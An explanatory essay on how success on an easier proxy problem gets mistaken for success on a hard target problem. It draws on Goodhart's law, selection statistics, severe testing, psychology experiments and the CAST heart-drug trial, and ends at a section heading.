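# When an Easier Problem Replaces the Hard One in Evaluation, and How to Guard Against It

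## The hard problem, the proxy problem and Goodhart's law

An evaluation tests whether something works, such as a drug, a telescope mirror or a method for making AI systems safe. Often nobody can run the test that would settle the question, because it would take years or need conditions that do not exist yet, so people run an easier one. For example, a teacher who wants to know whether a pupil can spell cannot dictate the whole dictionary, so she hands out a list of twenty words on Monday and dictates them on Friday. The pupil learns the list and gets all twenty right, then misspells several ordinary words in an essay the following week.

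Spelling in general is the *target problem* here, the hard problem that the evaluation is for. The twenty words are the *proxy problem*, the easier one that the teacher tests in its place. Full marks are a *passing result*, which is any outcome that an evaluation counts as a success, such as a high score or an accepted proof. This result tells the teacher something true about the pupil. But she makes an error if she writes "spells well" on the report card with no reason to think that success on rehearsed words carries over to unrehearsed ones. This error is called *substitution*, which means treating success on the proxy problem as success on the target problem without an argument that one carries over to the other.

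Proxies are common, usually for good reason. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth points out that people count steps as a proxy for health, and citations as a proxy for good research, because what they care about is hard to measure. Some proxies track only a few of the features that matter. Others cover all the features but weigh them too simply, or track something different that tends to correlate with the goal.

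Working on an easier problem can also be excellent practice. In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Pólya advised readers who were stuck to try a related problem first. For example, someone who needs the diagonal of a box with edges a, b and c can start with the diagonal of the face with edges a and b, which is √(a² + b²) by Pythagoras's theorem. That diagonal and the edge c form the short sides of a second right-angled triangle, so the diagonal of the box is √(a² + b² + c²). This works because the solver knows that the rectangle is the easier problem and returns to the box afterwards. A solver who gave √(a² + b²) as the answer for the box would have substituted the easier problem for the hard one, and anyone who knew the question would see that c was missing. In research, the missing part is seldom so easy to see, and the researchers themselves may overlook it. This is one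 reason why psychologists' work on "attribute substitution", the habit of answering an easier question without noticing, is relevant here.

### What has to carry over

The teacher lacks a *validity argument*: the stated reasons for expecting success on the proxy problem to carry over to the target problem. Specialists in educational testing have long worked on such arguments, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt their method to machine-learning benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems with a public ranking of results. They write the structure as

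M ∧ A → I

where M is the measurement, I the inference that someone wants to draw from it, and A the assumptions that connect the two. Substitution amounts to asserting I on the strength of M alone.

The procedure has four steps. The person making the argument states the intended claim and its scope, lists the conditions under which the score would support it, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the claim to what the evidence supports. A broad claim usually depends on several smaller inferences, each with its own conditions. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare these inferences to the spans of a bridge, an image they take from the testing theorist Michael Kane. If one inference fails, the conclusion may fail too, even if all the others hold.

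Their main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which image-recognition programs competed in the 2010s. Researchers treated progress on ImageNet as progress on image classification in general. This assumes that a program would do equally well on new photographs of the same kind, then on other collections, then on the task as a whole. The evidence for these steps is mixed. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set in 2019 using the original procedure, the programs did about 11 to 14 per cent worse, and other researchers found that small corruptions of the images cause sharp drops. But the programs' ranking stayed largely the same across collections. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept that a higher-ranked program is generally the better classifier, but advise caution about claims that its error rate will hold elsewhere.

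A related idea from psychology is *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or the ability to spell. Samuel Messick, a psychologist who worked on educational testing, described two ways a test can fall short. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test leaves out part of the construct, as a spelling list of only regular words does. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, the score depends on something outside the construct. When a spelling test is dictated, a pupil who is hard of hearing loses marks and a pupil with a good short-term memory gains them, though neither hearing nor memory is part of the ability to spell.

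ImageNet has both faults. Each photograph carries a single label, although roughly 20 per cent could plausibly take more than one, so the benchmark does not test whether a program can recognise several things in one picture. A program's score also depends partly on which of the correct labels the annotators happened to pick. The program may make five guesses, and it fails if none of them matches the official label, even when several name things that are in the photograph.

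### Goodhart's law

A second difficulty appears once people act on the score, as economists found in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the very measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that July, he remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it for control purposes. He writes that he meant this as a humorous throwaway line, based on limited observation.

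*Financial Innovations and Monetary Policy* (Moses, 1983) describes how such a collapse happened in the United States. The Federal Reserve watched a narrow measure of money called M1. Banks developed new instruments, such as overnight repurchase agreements and "sweep" accounts, that kept money available for spending during the day but out of the end-of-day reports. Recorded M1 could therefore stay within its limits even when the money people could spend exceeded them.

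The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to McIntyre (2000), she was following an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin. Her sentence is more general than Goodhart's and also more absolute, though a measure used as a target may get only slightly worse. A more careful statement is that a measure becomes a worse guide to the goal once someone uses it to select or reward people or systems.

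How much worse depends on the mechanism. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, using a model in which a regulator cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold.

- *Regressional*: the metric is the goal plus noise, so a high score picks out high noise along with high quality. Some of the pupils at the top of a spelling test were lucky in the words that came up.
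- *Extremal*: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may track storm damage well up to the speed that it was built for and read too low beyond it.
- *Causal*: the regulator's own action changes the relationship. Someone who builds many windmills where the wind is strongest will slow the wind there, and a teacher who alters the marks raises the metric and leaves the learning as it was.
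- *Adversarial*: other people with aims of their own act on the metric. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

The American banks fit the adversarial description best. The regressional variant can occur without bad faith or any change in the world, and Manheim and Garrabrant hold that it is unavoidable with any inexact metric.

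### Choosing the best of a hundred

Suppose that 100 candidate methods each have a true value V, and that a test gives each one a score S = V + X, where X is an error independent of V. Let V and X both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has variance 1 + 1 = 2 and standard deviation √2, about 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws is about 2.51 on average, so the top score is about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5. The expected true value behind a given score s is

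E[V | S = s] = s · Cov(V, S) / Var(S) = s / 2

which puts the winner's true value at about 1.8. The rest of its score is luck. Anyone who reports 3.5 as the quality of the winning method overstates it by a factor of two, even though the test has no bias for or against any single candidate.

| Candidates | Average top score | Expected true value of the winner | Average true value of the best candidate |
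|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The winner is still a good choice. A candidate picked at random has an expected value of 0, and the true value of the top-scoring candidate keeps rising as the list gets longer. *Constructing Goodhart*, an essay on how to model the law, argues that if the noise is unrelated to the goal and roughly constant in size, the best policy is to maximise the proxy as hard as possible. The harm in this case comes from how people interpret the score.

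All of this depends on the shape of the error. A normal distribution thins out very fast, so that of the draws above 4 standard deviations fewer than one in a hundred also exceed 5. The least improbable way to reach a very high score is therefore a combination of a good candidate and a lucky error. A heavy-tailed error thins out more slowly than an exponential curve, and then the least improbable way is a single enormous error on an ordinary candidate. If the error is independent of the true value and its tail is sufficiently heavier, the expected true value of everything above a cut-off c sinks back, as c rises, to the average of the whole population:

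E[V | S ≥ c] → E[V]

Very strict selection then gains nothing. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) makes a similar distinction using correlation. As selection tightens, the correlation between measure and goal weakens very slowly if the error is normally distributed, but it can turn negative if the error follows a power law, which has a particularly heavy tail.

Independence is a strong assumption, though, and without it a light tail gives no protection. For example, a test might measure candidates exactly unless their true value is within 1 of the average, in which case it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. These errors are light-tailed and average out to zero. Yet almost everyone who passes a strict enough cut-off will be a middling candidate with a large error, whose true value is at most 1 above the average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign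 Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a worse case, in which large errors go together with low true values. Selection then drives the goal towards zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail.

Selection can also leave things worse than they were at the start, typically when the proxy omits something that matters and resources are limited. Neth gives a toy example with two goods, x and y, whose sum is the true value. Limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Someone who starts at x = 3 and y = 3 has a total of 6. If they can measure only x and maximise it, x rises to about 4.25, y falls to 0, and the total drops to 4.25. If they start at x = 2 and y = 2, with a total of 4, maximising x still improves the total slightly. *Constructing Goodhart* retells the old story of a Soviet nail factory judged by the number of nails it makes. The factory does no harm if it raises that number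 by adding machines, but it can also shrink the moulds and turn out huge numbers of tiny, useless nails. *Constructing Goodhart* predicts that the trouble will start once the factory has used up the improvements that involve no trade-off, because making more nails then means making them smaller or weaker.

### How substitution and Goodhart's law combine

Substitution happens when someone chooses a test and interprets the result. It can happen with one pupil and one spelling list, without anyone gaming the test. Goodhart's law requires selection or reward, and it can operate without substitution. For example, a researcher who sees a top score of 3.5 and records 1.8 as the estimate has allowed for the regressional effect and misled nobody.

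Goodhart's law does the most damage when the proxy problem is easier than the target problem. An easier proxy usually has solutions that leave the target problem unsolved, and a search for high scores will tend to find them. In the example of the hundred methods, suppose that each method has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a trick that solves only the proxy problem and adds 10 points to its score. At least one such method appears in about 63 per cent of contests, and one then almost always wins. The average top score rises from 3.5 to nearly 8, while the expected true value of the winner falls from 1.8 to about 0.8. This can happen without any cheating, because the trick may be an accident of how somebody built the method. But if the next hundred candidates are variations on the winner, most of them may well inherit the trick.

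## Why passing results accumulate without warning

A team working on a proxy problem can collect passing results for years without learning anything more about the target problem, even if every result is correct. The following calculation uses made-up numbers to show how this happens.

Suppose that a team has a new method and sees three possibilities. The method may solve the target problem (probability 0.2), solve only the proxy problem (0.3) or solve neither (0.5). The team tests it again and again on the proxy problem. A method that solves the target passes each test with probability 0.95, and a method that solves only the proxy does just as well. A method that solves neither passes with probability 0.2. Each result is independent of the others, given which of the three possibilities is true. By Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the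 chance that the method solves the target after n passes in a row is

0.2 × 0.95ⁿ / (0.2 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.3 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.5 × 0.2ⁿ)

| Passes in a row | Solves the target | Solves only the proxy | Solves neither | Chance of passing the next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | under 0.001 | 0.95 |

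The first pass raises the chance that the method solves the target from 0.20 to 0.33, because a method that solves neither problem would probably have failed. By the fifth pass, the team has almost ruled out that possibility, and the chance is 0.40. More passes cannot raise it above the limit of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4, because a method that solves only the easier problem passes as often as one that solves the target.

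Nothing in the results shows when they stopped being informative. The tenth pass looks just like the first, and since the first was evidence, the tenth feels like evidence too. The team also gets better at predicting results. At the start it should expect the method to pass the next test with probability 0.58, and after five passes with probability 0.95. Correct predictions can easily feel like a growing understanding of the method, although the team has learned only that the method solves at least the proxy problem.

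More repetition does not help here, because it averages out luck, which inflated the top score among a hundred methods but is not the problem in this case. The ceiling depends on how many of the methods that solve the proxy also solve the target, which is what a validity argument has to establish. If methods that solve only the proxy had a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.3, a long run of passes would raise the probability that the team's method solves the target to 0.91, and the proxy would be a good one. Further passes can also lower that probability, because a method that solves only the proxy may be slightly better at it, as a specialist often is. If such a method passes 97 per cent of the tests and a method that solves the target passes 95 per cent, the probability that the team's method solves the target falls to about 0.31 after twenty straight passes.

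### Severe tests

Suppose that after the five passes the team adds a different kind of test. A method that solves the target passes it with probability 0.8, and a method that solves only the proxy passes it with probability 0.1. Before this test, the odds that the method solves the target are 2 to 3. A pass multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, giving 16 to 3, or a probability of about 0.84. A failure multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.9, giving 4 to 27, or a probability of about 0.13. Another test of the old kind would have left the odds at 2 to 3, because both kinds of method pass it with probability 0.95.

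The new test fails a good method one time in five, more often than the old tests do. It is still more informative than any number of them, because the two remaining possibilities lead to different pass rates only on the new test.

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues that a claim has good evidence only if it has passed a *severe test*, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. Data that agree with a claim are weak evidence for it if they would almost certainly have agreed even if the claim were false.

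A test can be severe for one claim and not for another. A method that didn't solve even the proxy problem would almost certainly have failed at least one of the five tests (the probability is above 0.999), so the claim that this method solves at least the proxy has passed severely. The claim that it solves the target has not passed severely, because a method that solves only the proxy would have failed at least one of the five with a probability of just 0.23, the same probability as for a method that solves the target. On the new test, a method that solves only the proxy fails with probability 0.9.

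Mayo criticizes starting from a prior probability such as 0.2, and judges a test by its error rates alone. But a Bayesian and a follower of Mayo would both advise this team to stop repeating the old test.

### Wason's number puzzle

Mayo's account descends from Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses. The psychologist Peter Wason wanted to know whether people do this without prompting. *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) describes an experiment with 29 psychology undergraduates, whom he tested individually. He told each student that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. The students wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when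 they felt highly confident.

Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule, and one never announced any. The most common wrong answer was that the numbers go up by two. One student tried 8 10 12, then 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5. She was told each time that the numbers fitted, so she announced that rule. But all four sets go up by two and are also in increasing order, so she would have heard "yes" under either rule.

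The students who succeeded tested an average of 8.0 sets before announcing a rule, compared with 3.7 for the others. Wason also counted how many of each student's sets conflicted with the reasons the student had given, and how many agreed with them. The successful students averaged 1.79 conflicting sets for every one that agreed, and the others averaged 0.24. One successful student tried 8 10 12 early on, with the idea of even numbers going up by two, but later tested 8 54 98 and then 1 17 23.

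Someone who believes that the numbers must go up by two can learn that this is wrong by trying a set such as 1 17 23, which breaks the guessed rule and still gets a "yes". Like the team's extra test, this set is useful because the two hypotheses predict different outcomes. Looking for a "no" is not enough, because a set such as 6 4 2 gets a "no" under both rules.

Many students found the correct rule after Wason told them that theirs was wrong. Of the thirteen who announced just one wrong rule, ten gave the correct rule next. But three students announced the same rule again in different words, apparently believing it was new.

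These numbers warrant some caution. Wason chose 2, 4, 6 because it suggests narrower rules than the true one, and he asked the students to use as few sets as possible, which may have encouraged them to announce a rule early. He also acknowledged that they may have expected a number puzzle with only one right continuation. Psychologists have since disputed whether the task reveals a bias at all, and *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, a later study of the same kind of problem, proposes alternatives to the bias interpretation. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that testing cases where one expects a "yes" is often sensible. The strategy fails in Wason's task because the guess is narrower than the true rule.

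This last point limits the comparison with research. In substitution, the belief is too broad, because the team thinks its method works on the target problem when it works only on the proxy. The team therefore needs to try cases that its claim covers but its tests have never included, whereas Wason's students needed to try numbers that their guess ruled out. But the team and the students who failed both spent their effort on tests where the rival hypotheses give the same result.

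### Answering an easier question

Wason's students at least knew what the question was. In other experiments people seem to lose hold of the question itself. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed in 2002 that people who face a difficult question "often answer an easier one instead, usually without being aware of the substitution", in a passage that Hazard (2019), in *Prereq*, quotes. They called this *attribute substitution* and gave three conditions for it:

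- The quality that the question asks about is hard to get at. Nobody substitutes anything when asked for their own birthday.
- A related quality comes to mind easily. Someone who has just been thinking about their love life, and is then asked how happy they are, may report how happy they are with their love life.
- The person does not notice and correct the swap on reflection.

An experiment that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1973 gives some of the most direct evidence. They wrote a personality sketch of a fictional graduate student, Tom W. One group rated how similar Tom was to the typical student in each of nine fields. A second group rated how likely he was to be studying each field, and a third estimated how many students each field had. Since the sketch was vague and unreliable, the second group should have favoured the large fields, but their likelihood ratings matched the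 first group's similarity ratings almost perfectly.

It is less clear that people literally swap one question for another. Hazard points out that someone who replaced the question and someone who applied a rule of thumb would give the same answer. He also notes that Kahneman often wrote only that people respond as if someone had asked them a different question. This matters little for evaluation, because the resulting report is the same. Hazard still finds the idea useful as a prompt to ask, after giving an answer, which similar but simpler question it would have fitted.

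In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Ten cents would be correct if the bat cost $1.00, which is an easier problem with almost the same wording.

Psychologists disagree about whether people notice when they substitute an easier question. In *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity*, De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013) compared the bat-and-ball problem with a control version that has the same structure but doesn't invite the substitution. People who got the bat-and-ball problem wrong were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the control version. De Neys and colleagues conclude that people who substitute an easier question have some sense that their answer is questionable.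 Another possible explanation is that a phrase like "more than the ball" makes a problem harder to read, and people may be less sure of any answer to a harder problem.

Any doubt people feel often fails to lead them to the right answer. *The formation and revision of intuitions* (2023), by Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick, tested how far hints help people solve the bat-and-ball problem, in 59 studies with more than 72,000 participants. One version multiplied the prices by a hundred and asked people to consider whether the answer could be $5. Most still answered $10, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023). Another version told people that 10 cents was wrong, and nearly half of the online participants still gave that answer, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd reports in his review of the studies, *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*. The most extreme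 version told people the answer was $5 and asked them to type 5 into the blank, and 23 per cent still got it wrong.

Some of that 23 per cent may not have read the question. Marginal Revolution suggests that others may have been joking, and proposes running the experiment with money at stake. Both explanations fit another of the results less well. Meyer and Frederick told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10. They had another group work out the prices themselves, and most wrongly arrived at the same $100 and $10. They then asked everyone whether the two prices differed by $100. Almost nobody who had been given the prices said they did, but three-quarters of those who had produced those prices themselves tried to argue that the difference was $100, according to CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*.

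The two sets of findings are compatible, because people can feel uneasy about an answer and still defend it. Other people may also not notice the unease, since a table of results does not usually show how confident the researchers were.

Encouraging people to think for longer had little effect in these studies, although time pressure made them do much worse. Changing the question so that the easy calculation no longer gave a plausible answer did work, Meyer told CUHK Business School. This is a reason to redesign a test rather than urge people to be careful with its results. The studies also cast some doubt on the idea that substitution is unconscious. Most people seem to get 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, and Byrd notes that they can often say so. They know what calculation they did but have not noticed that it answers a different question.

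### Surrogation

Accounting researchers have studied an error related to the one in bat-and-ball problems, but in a setting closer to working life. A firm cannot directly observe whether its strategy is succeeding, so it chooses measures. If the strategy is to keep customers satisfied, for example, it may use customer survey scores. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) call it *surrogation* when managers lose sight of the difference between the measures and the strategy and "act as though the measures were the construct of interest".

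Kahneman and Frederick's theory led researchers to predict that the error would be most common when managers' pay depends on a single measure of the strategy and less common when it depends on several. Two experiments supported this prediction. One plausible reason is that several measures of the same thing will sometimes disagree, and a manager who notices this has to remember what they are for.

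Pay makes surrogation worse but does not seem to be necessary for it. *Surrogation*, a later study of the roles of measurement and mental effort, found that the mere presence of a measure was enough to cause it. The study also found support for the theory that surrogating takes less effort than keeping the measure and the strategy distinct. Helping to choose the strategy seems to protect people, since Choi, Hecht and Tayler found in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* that managers who had done so were less prone to surrogation.

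Surrogation differs from Goodhart's law in that a manager who surrogates has come to believe in the measure, whereas the American banks that moved money out of the end-of-day reports knew the money was still there. That makes the error harder to correct from inside, because the manager doesn't see the flaws that someone gaming the measure could explain.

Of these experiments, the ones on surrogation are the closest match to a research group that reports a single headline score. The comparison is still an analogy, since the studies are about managers and business strategy. If it holds, a group should be safer using several different measures and having people on the team who remember why they chose them.

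### A planning exercise

The next evidence is anecdotal. Raymond Arnold, who runs workshops on planning, asked three junior researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend) to play levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Players normally learn its rules by moving things around, but Arnold had the researchers write out a complete plan, with a probability for each step, before making any move.

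Each of the three studied a level, concluded that it looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and put the chance that the assumption was true at about 70 per cent. When the plan based on it failed, they found another doubtful assumption and tried again. Each made three such predictions, and all nine were wrong. Their estimates stayed at about 70 per cent, except that one of the three once lowered his to 60 per cent. If the estimates had been accurate and the attempts independent, the chance of nine failures would have been about 1 in 40,000.

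The attempts were not independent, and Arnold had no control group. He also picked a game designed to be counterintuitive. A second group of young people did about as badly, but a later group that included more experienced researchers did better. One member of that group solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given an appropriately low estimate.

Arnold's participants, reasoning aloud, first said that they would not normally think the assumption likely, then noticed that the plan needed it, and ended up treating it as probable. Substitution often depends on a similar step. A team that can test only the proxy problem needs success there to carry over to the target, and may be tempted to treat that need as a reason to believe it will. Arnold's participants barely changed their estimates even though they learned from the game within minutes that they were wrong. A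 team that tests only the proxy doesn't get that quick feedback.

### From puzzles to research teams

In the experiments, intelligent adults made this kind of error with no pressure on them and nothing to gain, and doubt and extra time did not reliably correct it. So a team can mistake success on the proxy for success on the target without anyone being careless or dishonest.

These experiments do not show how often research teams make the error. Puzzle writers choose problems that mislead people, but most research questions are not designed to do so. Research teams also have months to work, specialist knowledge and colleagues who may object, and none of the experiments tested such groups. Meyer expects people to be as stubborn in financial decisions. For example, someone who borrows $100 and repays $10 a month for a year may think the interest rate is 20 per cent, when the effective annual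 rate is 41.3 per cent. He offers this as a prediction, and applying the results to laboratories would also be a prediction.

In some respects a team is worse off than the people in the experiments. Most of Wason's students corrected themselves after he told them they were wrong, but as Wason writes, "In real life there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences". A team that has spent years on a method also has far more reason to defend it than someone who has just worked out the price of a bat. This may have been true of the people who dismissed contrary readings of the Hubble telescope's mirror.

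People often blame institutions as well, arguing that results on easy problems are quick to get, easy to publish and attractive to funders. Speed alone can skew the record. If a test on the proxy takes a day and a test on the target takes a year, a team that runs both will have hundreds of proxy results for every target result, and its record will look overwhelmingly favourable even if the one target test failed.

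The point about publication is plausible but less certain. In the made-up example, a team that has passed five tests can expect to pass a sixth of the same kind with probability 0.95, and the new test with probability 0.38. If journals prefer successes, the team has a clear reason to choose the old test, although it would learn far more from the new one. Universities hire and promote people partly on citation counts and journal rankings, which give little credit for the datasets and software that a harder test often requires. The surrogation experiments suggest that rewards tied to a single measure can distort judgement, but they did not involve scientists. The claim about funders has the least support, since none of these experiments studied how funders award grants.

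## Heart-rhythm drugs judged by the heartbeat instead of survival

It takes years and many patients to learn whether a drug keeps people alive after a heart attack. In the 1980s, many doctors treating these patients relied on a faster measure, the number of extra heartbeats on an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). An extra beat occurs when a ventricle, one of the heart's two main pumping chambers, contracts too early. Suppressing extra beats was the proxy problem that stood in for the target problem of preventing death.

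Doctors had good reasons to believe in the proxy. Fleming and DeMets (1996) recount in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that irregular ventricular beats were associated with an almost fourfold higher risk of cardiac death, especially sudden death. Doctors also had a mechanism in mind, because an extra beat can set off ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver and stop pumping blood. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats effectively, so they seemed likely to save lives.

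Nobody had shown that removing the beats also removed the risk. Earlier trials of rhythm drugs had not settled the matter, and the reason may have been the choice of drugs or patients or the small numbers, according to CDEK, a database of drug trials at Washington University in St. Louis. Another possible explanation was that treating the rhythm did not improve survival. A pilot study then gave 502 patients one of four drugs or a placebo and followed each for a year, but it was not designed to compare death rates.

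Meanwhile, doctors were prescribing the drugs widely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved flecainide in 1985 and encainide in December 1986, for life-threatening rhythm disturbances and for some milder ones that caused symptoms. The FDA counted 586,000 prescriptions for the two drugs in 1987 and 790,000 in 1988, according to the Pink Sheet's April 1989 trade report, *Bristol-Myers' Enkaid, Riker's Tambocor Will Be Indicated Only for Life-Threatening Arrhythmias*. The manufacturers estimated that about 200,000 people were taking one of them.

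### A trial in which every patient had already passed

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in June 1987. The institute planned to enrol 4,400 patients at 27 centres and expected the trial to last until at least 1992. The patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none.

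The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes a run-in phase in which doctors gave each patient one of the three drugs and used a portable recorder to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75 per cent). The investigators randomly assigned each of these 1,727 to the drug that had done so or to a matching placebo. Patients with only partial suppression went into a separate substudy, as Epstein, Bigger and colleagues (1991) explain in *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)*.

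Everyone in the main comparison had therefore already had their extra beats suppressed by a drug. This gave the proxy the best chance of predicting survival, because it left out the people for whom the drugs had visibly failed. It also meant that if the drugs did not save lives, a failure to suppress the extra beats could not be the reason.

### The deaths

*Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports that an independent safety board reviewed the interim data on 11 April 1989 and was surprised to find far more deaths among patients taking encainide or flecainide than among those on placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The relative risk of death was 2.5 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The board's advice to stop both drugs reached the investigators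 on 20 April, and the FDA and the manufacturers warned doctors five days later.

The final count included a few more patients and deaths:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The drugs had increased deaths from arrhythmia, which they were supposed to prevent. After one year, 95 per cent of the patients on placebo were alive, compared with 90 per cent of those on the drugs, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). The investigators kept moricizine in the trial because the early data gave no reason to stop it, but later results showed that it also increased deaths.

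Probably only a count of deaths in comparable groups would have exposed the problem. The two groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks and other non-fatal events, so doctors who watched for side effects would have seen little wrong. Pratt and Moye (1990) point out in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that the manufacturers already had data on more than 3,000 patients, with no sign of such a danger. When someone with a damaged heart dies, it is easy to blame the existing damage. A doctor with twenty such patients would expect one to die in a year without the drugs and two with them, and the extra death would look like bad luck.

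Comparing patients whose extra beats disappeared with patients whose extra beats persisted would have been misleading, because a doctor who saw the first group live longer could easily have credited the drug. Epstein and colleagues studied 318 patients who survived the run-in but did not enter the randomised comparison. Of these, 8.5 per cent later died or needed resuscitation from a cardiac arrest, compared with 4 per cent of the patients who entered it and received a placebo. The placebo patients were no longer taking a drug that suppressed their extra beats, so the drug can't explain their better survival. They were probably healthier to begin with. Even after adjusting for differences such as age and earlier heart failure, patients whose beats were easy to suppress had about two-thirds of the others' risk of death or cardiac arrest from a disturbed rhythm.

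### How many people the drugs killed

If the trial's figures applied to everyone taking the drugs, and 200,000 people each had an extra 5 per cent chance of dying in a year, the drugs would have caused 10,000 additional deaths annually. In his book *Deadly Medicine*, Thomas Moore compared the toll to lives lost in war.

Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, tested this claim against national statistics. They found that the death rate from coronary disease fell steadily from 1982 to 1991, with no bump while the drugs were popular and no extra fall after sales of this class of drugs dropped by 75 per cent. They concluded that the data exclude 6,000 to 25,000 excess deaths a year.

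This is good evidence against the highest estimates, but it does not show the drugs were safe in ordinary use. Anderson and colleagues also found that the new drugs had not expanded the overall market, so they must largely have replaced older ones. If the older drugs were harmful too, switching would not have changed the national death rate. There is some reason to suspect they were harmful. Quinidine, an older rhythm drug, raised mortality from 0.8 to 2.9 per cent in six trials that Fleming and DeMets cite, although those patients had a different rhythm disorder.

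Marketing may help explain the drugs' popularity. According to Maloney, advertisements in medical journals had played down the risk that the drugs would cause dangerous rhythms. Philosophers of medicine often cite CAST as proof that trials are better evidence than reasoning about mechanisms. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, the philosopher Holman instead treats CAST as a case of massive sponsorship bias and doubts that it supports this general lesson. If he is right, the bias would explain why doctors found the proxy so convincing, but not why patients on the drugs died more often than patients on placebo.

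### Why correlation is not enough

Medical researchers call a measure such as the number of extra beats a *surrogate endpoint* when they use it in place of the outcome that matters to patients. "A correlate does not a surrogate make", Fleming and DeMets write. A made-up example shows why. Suppose that a patient's chance of dying within a year depends on the number of extra beats per hour, b, as follows:

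- on placebo: 2% + 0.1% × b
- on the drug: 9.5% + 0.1% × b

Within each group, patients with fewer extra beats are safer. If placebo patients have 30 extra beats an hour and the drug reduces this to 5, the risk is 2 + 3 = 5 per cent on placebo and 9.5 + 0.5 = 10 per cent on the drug. These totals match the one-year death rates in CAST.

The drug affects survival by two routes:

drug → fewer extra beats → fewer deaths

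drug → other effects on the heart → more deaths

The upper route lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points and the lower route raises it by 7.5, for a net increase of 5. The electrocardiogram shows the fall in extra beats but does not measure the harm on the lower route. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, since the treatment changes the relationship between the measure and the goal.

Nobody knows exactly how the drugs in CAST increased deaths. Drugs of this type can provoke dangerous rhythms, and Maloney suggests that they may make fibrillation more likely when part of the heart gets too little blood. They can also weaken the heart's contractions, which would fit the finding that 11 patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with 3 on placebo.

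CAST tested the drugs' total effect, so it could not isolate the effect of suppressing extra heartbeats. The American College of Cardiology concludes that suppressing these beats does not improve survival, but doing so could have saved some patients while the drugs' other effects killed more. Evidence from other drugs gives some reason to doubt that suppression matters much, because beta blockers improve survival after a heart attack and, according to Maloney, apparently do so for reasons unrelated to extra beats.

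### Prentice's criterion

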